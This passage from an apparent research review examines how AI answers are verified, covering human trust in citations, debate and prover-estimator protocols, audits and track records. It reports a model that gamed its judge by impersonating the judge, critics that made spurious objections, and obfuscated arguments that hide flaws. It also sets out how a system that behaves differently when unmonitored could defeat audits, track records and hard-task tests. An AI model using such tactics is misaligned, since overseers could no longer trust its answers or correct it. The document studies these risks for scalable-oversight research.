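If skills learned on checkable tasks also help with other tasks, rewarding only checkable answers would have a smaller downside. Some of the best evidence concerns answers that are hard to check but still have an answer key. Aggarwal and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on questions that covered the same topics but had different kinds of answers, then tested them on problems whose answers were complicated mathematical objects. Before training, the model scored 11.3.

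| Answers in the training questions | Score on complicated answers |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 25.0 |
| Numbers | 27.3 |
| Complicated mathematical objects | 29.7 |

The model gained 16.0 points from training on numbers, compared with 18.4 from training directly on complicated answers. Aggarwal and colleagues emphasise the remaining gap. They conclude from another comparison, which tracked progress on a separate set of questions, that training on simple answers is not enough. That can be true even though most of the benefit carried over in this test.

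Xu and colleagues found a larger gap. They tested models on 250 questions whose answers are hard to verify, using language models as markers. A model trained on questions with easily checked answers scored 53.0%. One trained on questions prone to false rejection scored 58.6% with a rule-based verifier and 68.7% with TinyV. Half of the test questions came from the same collection as the training questions prone to false rejection, so familiarity may explain some of the difference between 53.0% and 58.6%. It cannot explain the further ten points gained with TinyV, because the models scoring 58.6% and 68.7% trained on the same questions. Much of what looks like poor transfer may therefore come from false rejections during training.

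#### Tasks with no answer key

When a task has no answer key, developers need another source of reward, and one option is a judge trained on checkable tasks. Aggarwal and colleagues trained a language model to assess answers on tasks where its assessments could be checked, then used its comparisons of answers to reward another model. They report that this worked better than using a conventional model of human preferences, including on instruction-following tasks with no checker. This is fairly direct evidence that skill at judging can carry over to tasks without a checker, but measuring the improvement on those tasks still depends on somebody's judgement.

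A judge can also work from a rubric, a list of things that a good answer should contain. Gupta and Joshi describe such an experiment on medical questions. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited items that the answer did not actually satisfy rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong judge, there was no such rise. Even so, when other judges compared answers without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of the questions. The training had improved what the rubric measured but made the answers worse in other ways, just as a formal proof can satisfy a specification that leaves out something important.

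A model can generate its own rewards by treating its most common answer as correct. Gupta and Joshi report that this can help on small sets of questions but breaks down in long training. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the rewards kept rising. A few certificates can prevent this breakdown. In one mathematics experiment, a Lean proof had to confirm the most common answer before the model could earn a reward for it. The resulting models did almost as well as models trained with an answer key. In one comparison, the average scores were 35.40 with Lean proofs and 35.56 with the answer key.

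Verifier errors on one task can also harm a model's performance on others. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers added errors to the rewards while training a small Llama model. Its score on a separate set of science questions fell from 73.9 to 43.9. The errors were artificial and probably not all false rejections, so the size of this drop is weak evidence about ordinary training.

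There is less evidence on whether a model that learns to give checkable answers in mathematics also becomes clearer about other subjects, or less willing to give sound answers that nobody can check. Kirchner and colleagues expected that training on varied subjects could make answers more legible in subjects without answer keys, but they used only one set of problems and did not test this. Forecasting would be a good test because researchers could ask a model for forecasts before and after such training, then score both sets once the outcomes were known.

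## Experiments on people's trust in answers with and without evidence

Once an AI system is in use, the verifier is often a person reading its answers, who can make the same two mistakes as an automatic verifier. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) calls them under-trust, which leads people to reject output that would have helped them, and over-trust, which leads them to accept output that is wrong. Many experiments measure how much people's trust changes when an answer comes with evidence. Few can show that trust was too low or too high, because the right level of trust depends on how often true and false answers come with evidence, as in the calculation with Bayes' rule.

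### Whether a citation's presence or its content matters

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 online participants ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw zero, one or five citations, shown as small numerals. For some participants, the software replaced the real links with random ones from other people's questions. Relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and random ones by about 0.13. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

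On these figures, two thirds of a citation's effect depended on its relevance, but few participants could have known whether a citation was relevant. They had to hover over the numeral to see the link's address, and did so for 193 of 1,976 cited answers (about 10%). For those checks to lower average trust by 0.27 points, each would have had to lower trust in that answer by nearly three points. But answers whose random citations people checked averaged 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations and just over 8.1 for all cited answers. Chance differences between the groups may therefore explain much of the 0.27-point gap. The analysis also treated each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes all the effects look more certain than they are.

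A much larger experiment found a smaller effect. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 US adults answers to nine search questions, such as how often adults need vaccines. Everyone saw the same text, taken from Google's AI search. Adding references raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale. For seven of the questions, Li and Aral sometimes replaced one reference with a broken or irrelevant link, which lowered trust by 0.02 points, too little to distinguish from zero. They never replaced all of an answer's references, so people might still notice an answer whose links are all bad.

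*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the mere presence of sources affects how accurate people think an answer is. Each of 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some screenshots included source icons, which nobody could open, some included a statement of the chatbot's confidence, and some included neither. Perceived accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the versions.

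Adding a citation seems to raise trust slightly, by about 4% of the scale's range in Ding and colleagues' experiment and 1.5% in Li and Aral's. People who do not open a citation cannot respond to its content, so we can learn little from these experiments about how they would judge evidence they had read.

### Rejecting correct answers and accepting wrong ones

A rise in trust is an improvement only if it is larger for correct answers than for wrong ones, and none of the effects above shows that. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured how often people trusted wrong answers and distrusted correct ones. They gave 308 US adults eight factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An AI system called Theta answered each question, and participants did not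 know that it was right only half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

| What came with the answer | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.8% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 21.8% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 26.6% | 68.2% |
| An explanation and sources | 20.1% | 76.9% |

When answers came without explanations or sources, people doubted correct ones too much and wrong ones too little. Explanations made people more willing to accept any answer, whether it was correct or wrong. Sources helped them tell the two apart, mostly by leading them to accept fewer wrong answers. Rejections of correct answers also fell by six points with sources, but that fall was not statistically significant on its own.

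The high rates partly reflect the choice of questions. Kim and colleagues used only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answer often seemed more plausible. Participants who saw bare answers were right 44.5% of the time, less often than they would have been if they had accepted every answer from Theta. In a smaller study, 16 people used ChatGPT freely to answer questions. They accepted 33 of its 34 correct first answers and 9 of its 13 wrong ones, so under-trust was rare in this more ordinary use.

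Which error is more common also depends on how accurate the AI system is. Suppose people kept rejecting 32.8% of correct bare answers and accepting 78.2% of wrong ones. With a system that is right half the time, they would make 16 wrong rejections and 39 wrong acceptances per 100 answers. With a system that is right 90% of the time, they would make 30 wrong rejections and 8 wrong acceptances. The two errors are equally common when the system is right about 70% of the time. People would probably come to trust a more accurate system more, and so reject fewer correct answers than in this calculation. But if their trust grows more slowly than the system's accuracy, wrong rejections could become the main problem as AI improves.

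#### Treating a missing source as a warning

Kim and colleagues' experiment is also a rare case in which we know how people should respond to missing evidence. The researchers attached sources to half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones, so a missing source was no evidence against an answer (c and f were both 0.5 in the notation used for Bayes' rule). Yet 29 participants wrote that they had given a different answer from Theta's because Theta's had no sources, and one called the lack of links "a red flag". These participants discounted uncertified answers too much, although they had no way of knowing that sources were unrelated to accuracy. In everyday use, a missing source may well be a mild warning.

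The average effect was small. Participants rejected 27.3% of correct answers without sources and 25.2% of those with sources they did not open. The lack of sources therefore explains few of the rejections. Most of them probably happened because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that mislead intuition.

### What happens when people look at the evidence

Opening a source went with better judgement in Kim and colleagues' experiment. The table combines answers with and without explanations.

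| | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No sources supplied | 27.3% | 80.5% |
| Sources supplied but not opened | 25.2% | 75.8% |
| At least one source opened | 18.3% | 63.0% |

People chose whether to click, so part of the difference may be because more careful people clicked more. Those who opened a source behind a wrong answer still accepted the answer 63% of the time, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Some may have opened only one of the three links or missed the passage that mattered.

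Most of the 308 participants (189) did not open a single source. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) found similar behaviour on several commercial chatbots. ChatGPT's users checked references most, but they hovered over them only about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12% of the time. Yet in a survey of 1,000 US users by Warren and colleagues, about 95% said they verified chatbots' answers at least some of the time. Both findings can be true, since a person who checks one answer in ten does verify some of the time.

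#### Evidence that people can see without clicking

Evidence can have a much larger effect when people do not have to open it. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, each with 90 online participants whose work involved data analysis. Participants rated ten claims about visitors to a shopping website from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). One group saw only the claims, another also saw the computer code that produced them, and a third saw a panel showing each step of the analysis and its result.

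The first experiment used the same set of correct claims in every condition. The average rating was 0.93 for bare claims, 2.44 with code and 2.55 with the panel. The 1.62-point difference between the panel and bare claims is 27% of the scale, many times larger than the effect of adding references in the other experiments. This looks like strong evidence that people doubt uncertified claims too much.

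But the question asked how accurate each claim seemed "based on the above information", and people who saw bare claims had almost no information. A rating of 0.93 may mean "probably right, but I can't tell", which would be reasonable. Participants also did not know how often the chatbot was right, so we can't say how much they should have believed it.

In the second experiment, four of the ten claims were wrong. One was that more than 2,000 times as many visits came from the United States as from Colombia. The ratio in the data was 1,844.

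| | Nothing | Code | Panel of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the six correct claims | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| Average rating of the four wrong claims | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |

Without evidence, people rated wrong claims higher on average than correct ones. The panel appears to have solved this problem, but the interface had already marked every error in red, so the rating of −2.17 shows that people accept a clear verdict and is weaker evidence of whether they can find errors themselves. The code tests this ability better because nothing in it pointed to the mistakes. People who saw the code were, on average, undecided about the wrong claims, and some noticed nothing wrong.

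Code also raised ratings of correct claims nearly as much as the panel did, although 17 of the 30 people who saw it in the first experiment were beginners at programming or had never programmed. Some of them may have trusted the claims because they came with code, even if they couldn't follow it. An overseer could likewise trust a claim because it comes with a long Lean proof, although the proof has also passed a mechanical check.

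### Labels, percentages and highlighting

People may also doubt an answer because an AI system wrote it. Li and Aral tested this by presenting the same text either as an AI answer or as an ordinary search result. The AI version scored 0.04 points lower for trust and 0.14 points lower for willingness to share it with a friend. The effect on trust did not hold in one of their statistical checks, and the two versions also differed in page layout. Adding references raised willingness to share by 0.12 points, nearly offsetting the effect of the AI label.

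These effects are smaller than the older idea of "algorithm aversion" might suggest. That idea comes from a 2015 paper by Dietvorst and colleagues, which found that people forgive errors by AI less readily than errors by humans, according to MIT's *How we really judge AI*. Later experiments often found the opposite preference. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies), explains the conflict by finding that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than a human and do not think the task calls for personal treatment. Otherwise, they prefer a human.

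Another meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), covers two decades of experiments on consumers, with 76,142 participants. On average, people responded 0.21 standard deviations less favourably to AI, a small difference. According to the paper, this resistance depends on context, changes quickly and often results from how researchers study it. Much of the resistance concerns products and services, so it is only indirect evidence about belief in factual claims.

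In Law and colleagues' second experiment, people who saw the chatbot's errors marked in red rated its overall reliability at 0.77, compared with 1.80 for those who saw code. But they still rated its correct claims at 2.79, because each came with its own evidence. They would have had to judge a claim without evidence by the chatbot's damaged reputation. If a certificate protects a true claim from the effects of a system's other mistakes, visible mistakes could widen the gap in trust between certified and uncertified claims. Law and colleagues did not test this, since nobody in their experiment saw both kinds of claim.

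#### Stating how sure the system is

An AI system can also attach a statement of confidence to a claim it cannot certify. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people rated answers marked as high confidence (85%) 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and answers marked as low confidence (30%) 3.62. People who took those percentages at face value should have given very different ratings. In interviews with eight users, some thought a percentage meant the chance that the answer was correct, some thought it meant the share of the answer that was correct, and others the share that came from its source. A forecast of 7% with a confidence rating beside it would be even easier to misunderstand.

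Li and Aral tested coloured highlighting instead. They told participants that green text meant Google had found similar content elsewhere, while orange text meant it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. The orange label combines claims that evidence contradicts with claims that nobody has settled, as a checker with only two verdicts does. Answers with only orange highlighting scored 0.34 points lower for trust than answers with both colours, a larger effect than references had. The orange claims in the experiment did conflict with evidence online, so some loss of trust was reasonable.

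### Whether people are sceptical enough of silence

Economists have studied a different kind of missing evidence, where the person making a claim has the evidence and decides whether to show it. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a simple laboratory disclosure game in which senders held private information and chose whether to reveal it to receivers. According to classical theory, receivers' scepticism should make senders reveal nearly everything.

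Senders revealed favourable information but withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence, at least until they got repeated feedback. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average, and senders who expected receivers to react more favourably to silence withheld more.

Suppose a sender sees a number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and earns more the higher the receiver guesses. If senders reveal 3, 4 and 5 but hide 1 and 2, the average hidden number is 1.5. A receiver who guesses 2.5 whenever the sender is silent is therefore guessing too high on average, so a sender with a 2 earns more by hiding it.

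People may respond to all missing evidence with the same moderate doubt, which would reconcile this result with the participants who treated a missing source as a red flag. Such people would be too trusting in the laboratory game, where strong scepticism was correct because every sender had something to reveal. They would also be too sceptical of an AI system's honest forecast, because an AI system can lack a certificate for a true claim. The experiments are consistent with this explanation, but none of them tested the same people in both situations.

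### How much applies to trained overseers

Nearly all these participants were members of the public with little at stake. Li and Aral paid a fixed $2.40 and Kim and colleagues a fixed $3.75, so accepting a wrong answer did not reduce a participant's pay. A professional overseer whose job is to find errors should open far more than a tenth of the citations. The low rates of checking are probably the result that applies least to professional overseers, although one with thousands of claims to review might also start to skip citations.

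Some evidence suggests that experience affects trust. In Li and Aral's experiment, references raised trust more among people without a college degree and among those who did not work in technology. People who often used AI also trusted AI search results more. Trained overseers might therefore pay less attention to the mere presence of a certificate and be less wary of an AI label. Jin, Luca and Martin's finding about feedback also suggests that experience matters, since an overseer who regularly learns which claims were true has a chance to correct mistaken habits. Such feedback is easier to get for claims about software bugs than for forecasts about 2040.

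Higher stakes may not improve judgement in every respect. Warren and colleagues found that people rated medical answers as less accurate than answers about plants or physics, whether or not the answers were correct. High stakes are a reason to be careful about acting on an answer, but not a reason to believe it less. The lower ratings may also reflect unfamiliarity, since few people know the usual dose of a blood pressure drug. A pharmacist would surely have judged that answer better and had less need of a source. Across all the topics, people rated correct answers only 0.15 points higher than wrong ones on the five-point scale.

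### The missing experiment

None of these experiments had experts judge the same correct claim with and without a certificate while knowing how often true claims have one. Law and colleagues came closest, but only three of the 90 participants in their first experiment described themselves as expert data analysts, and no participant knew how often the chatbot was right.

A better experiment could use 400 mathematical claims, of which 320 are true and 80 false. The researchers would have a proof of every true claim but show each expert the proofs for only 45% of them, chosen at random separately for each expert. The experts would know all these figures, state the probability that each claim is true, and earn more for accurate probabilities. Because they would recognise some claims as true or false by themselves, the researchers would average the probabilities given to claims shown without proofs.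 This average should be 0.69, since the proportions match the earlier example with Bayes' rule, and a much lower average would be clear evidence of excessive discounting.

The researchers could then show another group the proofs of 95% of the true claims, which would lower the correct average to 0.17. If the experts in both groups gave similar answers, they would be responding to the missing proof without considering how likely a true claim was to have one.

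Researchers could use forecasts to test whether people who get used to demanding proof also demand it for claims that cannot be proved. One group of experts could judge a set of AI forecasts alone, and another could judge the same forecasts mixed in with proved theorems. The theorems would provide no information about whether the forecasts were right, so if the second group believed the forecasts less, that would be a mistake.

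## Oversight experiments with judges who cannot check the answer

In most experiments on trust, people could have checked an answer by opening a source or doing some arithmetic. Someone overseeing a more capable AI system will often have no source to open and an argument too long to read. Researchers have proposed several methods to help overseers, including debate between two AI systems, random audits, and training on easier questions, but each method leaves some true claims uncertified.

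### Flaws that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests of debate in which people played the debaters and the judge, mostly on physics questions. Dishonest debaters at first did well by being evasive or ambiguous. New rules dealt with these tactics, but the researchers had no remedy for another, the obfuscated argument.

To build an obfuscated argument, a debater with a false answer picks a related claim that would be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true even though the answer is wrong. The debater argues for this claim, uses it to support the answer, and repeats this many times. The result is a long argument with a mistake somewhere, but even its author doesn't know where. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong, but can only reply that each step has a small chance of being the faulty one.

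Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody has published. A fast test proves that the number has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater claims that it has no factor below some number X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without finding a factor. A judge might still recognize the dishonest argument in this example, because the proof behind the fast test is much easier to check than a search for factors. In the physics debates, Barnes and Christiano found no such sign that distinguished dishonest arguments from honest ones.

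Random checks will usually miss a single wrong step in a long argument. Suppose an argument has 1,000 necessary steps, and half of all such arguments are sound while the rest have one wrong step. If a judge checks 20 steps at random and finds no mistake, the judge's confidence that the argument is sound should rise only from 50% to 50.5%. A judge who rejects every argument of this kind rejects as many sound ones as unsound ones.

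Honest arguments often look like this. Barnes and Christiano wrote out about 30 claims of one honest argument about physics and were still less than halfway through. To side with the honest debater on a single claim, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of it. An expert may also reach an answer by a shortcut that relies on years of experience, and then have to build a much longer argument for a layperson. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can write out an argument that would justify a layperson in the same confidence.

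A judge who is certain that such an argument is wrong discounts it too much, since the warranted belief is about 50%. Refusing to reward it in training is easier to defend, because a system that can earn rewards with obfuscated arguments will learn to produce more of them, and the share of sound arguments will fall. Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges can trust only arguments that are short enough to search for a flaw or that stay correct unless they contain many flaws.

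### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras replied in 2025 with a protocol that takes away the advantage of hiding a flaw. In earlier debates, the critic had to find the faulty step. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, the critic only has to say how likely each step is to be right:

1. Alice, the prover, says whether a claim is true. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that it is true.
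2. Alice divides the claim into smaller claims that together settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how they depend on one another.
4. Alice picks one of them and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. The debate then continues with that claim.
5. In the last round a human judges a claim small enough to settle directly.

Alice gains when Bob's probability is wrong in the direction she named and loses when it is wrong in the other. The possible reward grows each round, so the final human judgement counts most.

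Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with 100 necessary steps, in ten groups of ten. One step is wrong, and neither system knows which. Bob says that the conclusion is false, that each group has a 90% chance of being sound, and that each step in the group Alice picks has a 99% chance of being right. These figures are consistent, so Alice can't profit from a contradiction between them. If she says that 99% is too low for some step, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the remaining case, so her average gain is zero. She also earns nothing for her original answer, because Bob said it was false.

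Now suppose that all 100 steps are right and Alice knows it. Bob can give the same figures. Alice can prove that 99% was too low, but this earns her only 0.01, which may not be enough to win. The protocol therefore guarantees success to an honest prover only if the argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. In the chain of 100 steps, a 1% doubt about each step can overturn the conclusion. By contrast, if eight of 12 studies favour a drug, two of the eight would have to be wrong to erase the majority, which requires a doubt of roughly 25% about each.

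The paper accepts that honest provers will lose if all their arguments are unstable, because the protocol cannot distinguish such arguments from false ones. One stable argument for a claim is enough, even if the prover's other arguments for it are unstable. Arguments in science and law often rest on many pieces of evidence, so they may be stable. Long mathematical derivations usually aren't, though the result could be proved formally instead.

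The guarantee also requires Alice to be able to tell whether each smaller claim is true. It doesn't help an AI system that recognises a good plan from experience but can't settle the claims that would justify it. Bob needs somewhat more computing power than Alice, and the computation he needs rises exponentially with the number of claims at each step, so Alice must divide her argument into small groups. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem that came from the original definition of stability.

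Another condition is that training has to find the strategies the theory describes. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator on questions about long reading passages, with a more capable model judging the final claims. The systems settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information, rather than learning to reason truthfully. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what this kind of training can learn, and deny that the models' size is the only cause. But the models they trained, based on a one-billion-parameter version of Llama, sometimes failed to state a valid probability, so the experiment is a poor guide to what much more capable models would do.

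### Debates before human and AI judges

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant answered hard questions much better than either the people or the assistant could alone. Later work compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that AI judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every kind of task when the adviser argued for a randomly chosen side. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the AI judge in one earlier experiment believed a lone adviser about 90% of the time. A judge that trusting accepts most wrong answers, though it rejects few correct ones. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With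 Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that training the debaters raised a judge's accuracy by four percentage points.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gain from debate in an experiment with people. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, such as supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. The researchers arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the topic. Participants then read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, or heard from a single copy that argued for one side. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with the single copy.

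Debate's benefit is less clear than these figures suggest. Random guessing would also have raised the first group's accuracy from 41.3% to about 50%. The percentages imply groups of about 92 and 80 people, so chance could explain the nine-point difference between their final scores. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by confidence, did best, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%, but about a third of the combined verdicts were still wrong.

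Carro and colleagues also tested what happens if an overseer keeps only confident verdicts. Among people who had read a debate, 61.3% of all verdicts were correct, compared with 75.0% of those with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 27.6% of verdicts met that threshold, so the overseer would discard about two thirds of the correct verdicts, but the discarded verdicts were right only about 56% of the time, which is little better than guessing.

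AI judges gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. In another test, the researchers instructed copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false belief about the topic:

| | Accuracy of judges with a true belief | Accuracy of judges with a false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 91.4% before, 93.4% after | 13.1% before, 8.1% after |
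| Lone adviser | 92% before, 75% after | 11% before, 21% after |

Debate mostly left these judges' beliefs unchanged. The lone adviser talked some of them out of false beliefs, but more of them out of true ones. Group discussion could also lead judges to abandon correct answers. In panels of three copies of the same model, a judge who alone was right gave in to the other two 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone was wrong did so 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, judges who alone were wrong gave in more often than those who alone were right.

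#### Accepting wrong answers and rejecting correct ones

Overall accuracy does not show which kind of mistake debate prevents. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) separately measured how often a judge accepted wrong answers and how often it rejected correct ones on programming and logic problems. One model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. In three of five combinations of models, adding the critic cut the share of wrong answers the judge accepted by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. The share of correct answers the judge rejected stayed roughly the same.

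One of these judges, Claude Opus 4.5, had the opposite bias from the others. It was too reluctant to accept correct answers when it saw only the answer, and the largest change in its verdicts after a debate was that it accepted more of them. This is a rare direct observation of a judge that doubted unsupported answers too much. It suggests that a critic can reduce this doubt, presumably because an answer that survives criticism is more credible.

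In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising correct answers, and debate did not help. These judges also checked less when they had a critic. One of them worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31% with one. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing for both problems before relying on debate. They hope debate will also help with research proposals and long-term plans, but they tested it only on tasks where the judge could see the whole problem and the answer, and a program could confirm who was right.

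#### Debate during training

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family on mathematics problems. A weaker model judged the answers without seeing the answer key. Without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge, for instance by inserting text that impersonated the judge, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the model kept its accuracy. The best accuracy was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when the model trained on the answer key.

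The critic could also mislead the judge. In early runs with no word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost all the problems, meaning the judge rejected almost every answer. The model was probably solving more than half of the problems, so most of these rejections must have been wrong. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but also prevents a critic from properly explaining a subtle error. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, which Kenton and colleagues describe, the critic learned to make spurious objections, yet the accuracy of the proposed answers still rose. A judge's verdicts can therefore become an unreliable guide to which answers are true and still be useful for training.

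Kenton and colleagues then rewarded a critic for persuading the judge that right answers were right and wrong answers were wrong. The same model had quickly learned to recognise correct answers, but it was slow to learn how to convince the judge of them. So even on mathematics problems, a system can recognise a correct answer and fail to get a weaker judge to accept it.

When the researchers weakened the judge, it failed to catch quotations the critic had invented, and letting the first model reply to the critic made the judge more reliable. Elasky and colleagues found that replies made no difference, but they did not train their debaters, and their more successful judges were already checking the critic's claims.

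### Extending trust from checked claims to unchecked ones

An overseer can also judge an uncertified claim by the same system's record on claims that somebody could check. This avoids the unstable arguments that make debate fail, because nobody has to argue for the claim itself.

A track record is the simplest version. If a system was right on 900 of 1,000 claims whose truth later became known, an overseer can reasonably give a similar new claim a probability of 0.9, with or without a certificate. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on conformal methods, which use past cases with known outcomes to set a threshold for new decisions. These methods usually assume that new cases resemble the old ones. This assumption is reasonable for next month's weather, but much less so for a plan unlike any the system has proposed before.

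Random audits give a better sample. Suppose experts spend a week on each of 100 claims, drawn at random from 10,000, and find that three are false. Probably about 3% of all the claims are false, with a plausible range of 1 to 9%. The overseer can then give each of the 9,900 unaudited claims a probability of about 0.97 of being true. A rule that required certificates would have rejected them all. Random audits may be the most practical remedy for excessive doubt about claims that can be checked, but only with a lot of work.

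A third method is to supervise a system on easy tasks and test it on hard ones. Burns and colleagues (2024, summarised by Elasky and colleagues) showed that training on a weaker model's labels can bring out a stronger model's abilities. Testing such a method requires questions that the supervisor can't answer but somebody else can. Bowman and colleagues used this design, known as sandwiching because the AI system's ability lies between that of its human supervisors and that of experts. If the supervised system does well by the experts' standard, we have some reason to trust it on slightly harder questions that the experts can't answer.

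#### Systems that behave differently when nobody can check

All three methods assume that a system is about as truthful when nobody can check its claims as when somebody can. A system that can tell the difference could defeat each of them:

- **Track records** include only claims whose truth became known. A system could be accurate about next year and slant its forecasts for 2040, and its record would stay excellent.
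- **Audits** work on hidden samples, but auditors can't settle every claim they draw. If 1,000 of the 10,000 claims are beyond any expert, a system could lie about all of them and still pass. A single lie among 10,000 claims also has only a 1% chance of being in a sample of 100, so lying pays on average unless the penalty is more than 99 times the gain.
- **Tests on hard tasks** use questions that some expert can answer. A system that is honest only when an expert could catch it would pass every such test, then mislead people about the questions that no expert can answer.

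If training rewards a system only on claims that somebody can check, the training doesn't correct its errors on other claims. Those errors could drift towards whatever people find plausible, even if the system has no plan to deceive.

凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found models sometimes changed their behaviour depending on whether anyone was monitoring them. Reading a model's written reasoning is also becoming a weaker safeguard. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in tests, GPT-6 Astra could solve without written working problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for earlier models.

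Overseers could test whether a system is less accurate when its answers seem impossible to check by asking such questions when they secretly know the answers, such as the result of an unpublished experiment. If the system is much less accurate on these than on equally hard questions that are obviously checkable, overseers should trust its other uncheckable claims less. A very capable system might recognise the test, so similar accuracy on both would be only moderately reassuring.

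### What excessive doubt could cost

The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes an ambitious goal for debate, in which every debate over an answer people rely on ends with a human fully understanding why the answer is correct. This would protect strongly against deception, but overseers who required it for every answer would lose whatever a system has learned from experience and cannot explain. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions depend on such knowledge.

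Researchers have observed lost capability in training, both from the legibility tax and from automatic verifiers that reject correct answers. The larger loss, in which overseers ignore good advice because nobody can verify it, is so far supported only by argument. Measuring it would require finding out how much of the ignored advice was right.

The evidence is clearer that AI development favours work that can be certified. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post about the paper of the same name, Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that many of AI's most impressive abilities come from training on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check success. They add that even a coding agent should write code that people can maintain and that passes its tests. Elasky and colleagues say that performance lags in creative writing and the design of scientific experiments,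 where success is harder to check. But this pattern doesn't show that anyone doubts uncertified claims too much. Automatic checks are an easy source of rewards, so developers would probably favour these tasks even if their beliefs about every uncertified claim were exactly right.

Excessive doubt could also discourage people from using AI in conceptual alignment research, which uses argument to work out what would make an advanced AI system safe and which methods could achieve that. Such work rarely produces a theorem or a test score. If researchers ignored AI contributions to it while using AI freely to write code and run experiments, work on making AI more capable could speed up more than work on making it safe. This consequence is also untested, since none of these experiments measured how researchers use AI or whether they reject good conceptual work.

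Too much trust would also be dangerous here. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* warns that on hard-to-verify questions, models may become more compelling faster than they become accurate, which could undermine alignment research. A persuasive but mistaken argument that a training method is safe could do far more harm than leaving a good idea unused. Researchers can limit both risks by treating an AI system's conceptual arguments as ideas to develop and criticise, and requiring stronger evidence before anyone relies on them to deploy a system.

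## How mathematicians received AI proofs in 2026

In 2026 mathematicians had to judge AI-written proofs in their own fields, some with a formal certificate and some without. Nobody assigned the certificates at random, so differences in how people received the proofs may come from the subject, the author or the fame of the problem. But these mathematicians were experts doing their ordinary work, unlike the participants in most of the experiments on trust or oversight.

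### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The largest set of such proofs appeared on 6 October, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The company included Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and promised to add more as it obtained them. It warned in the repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

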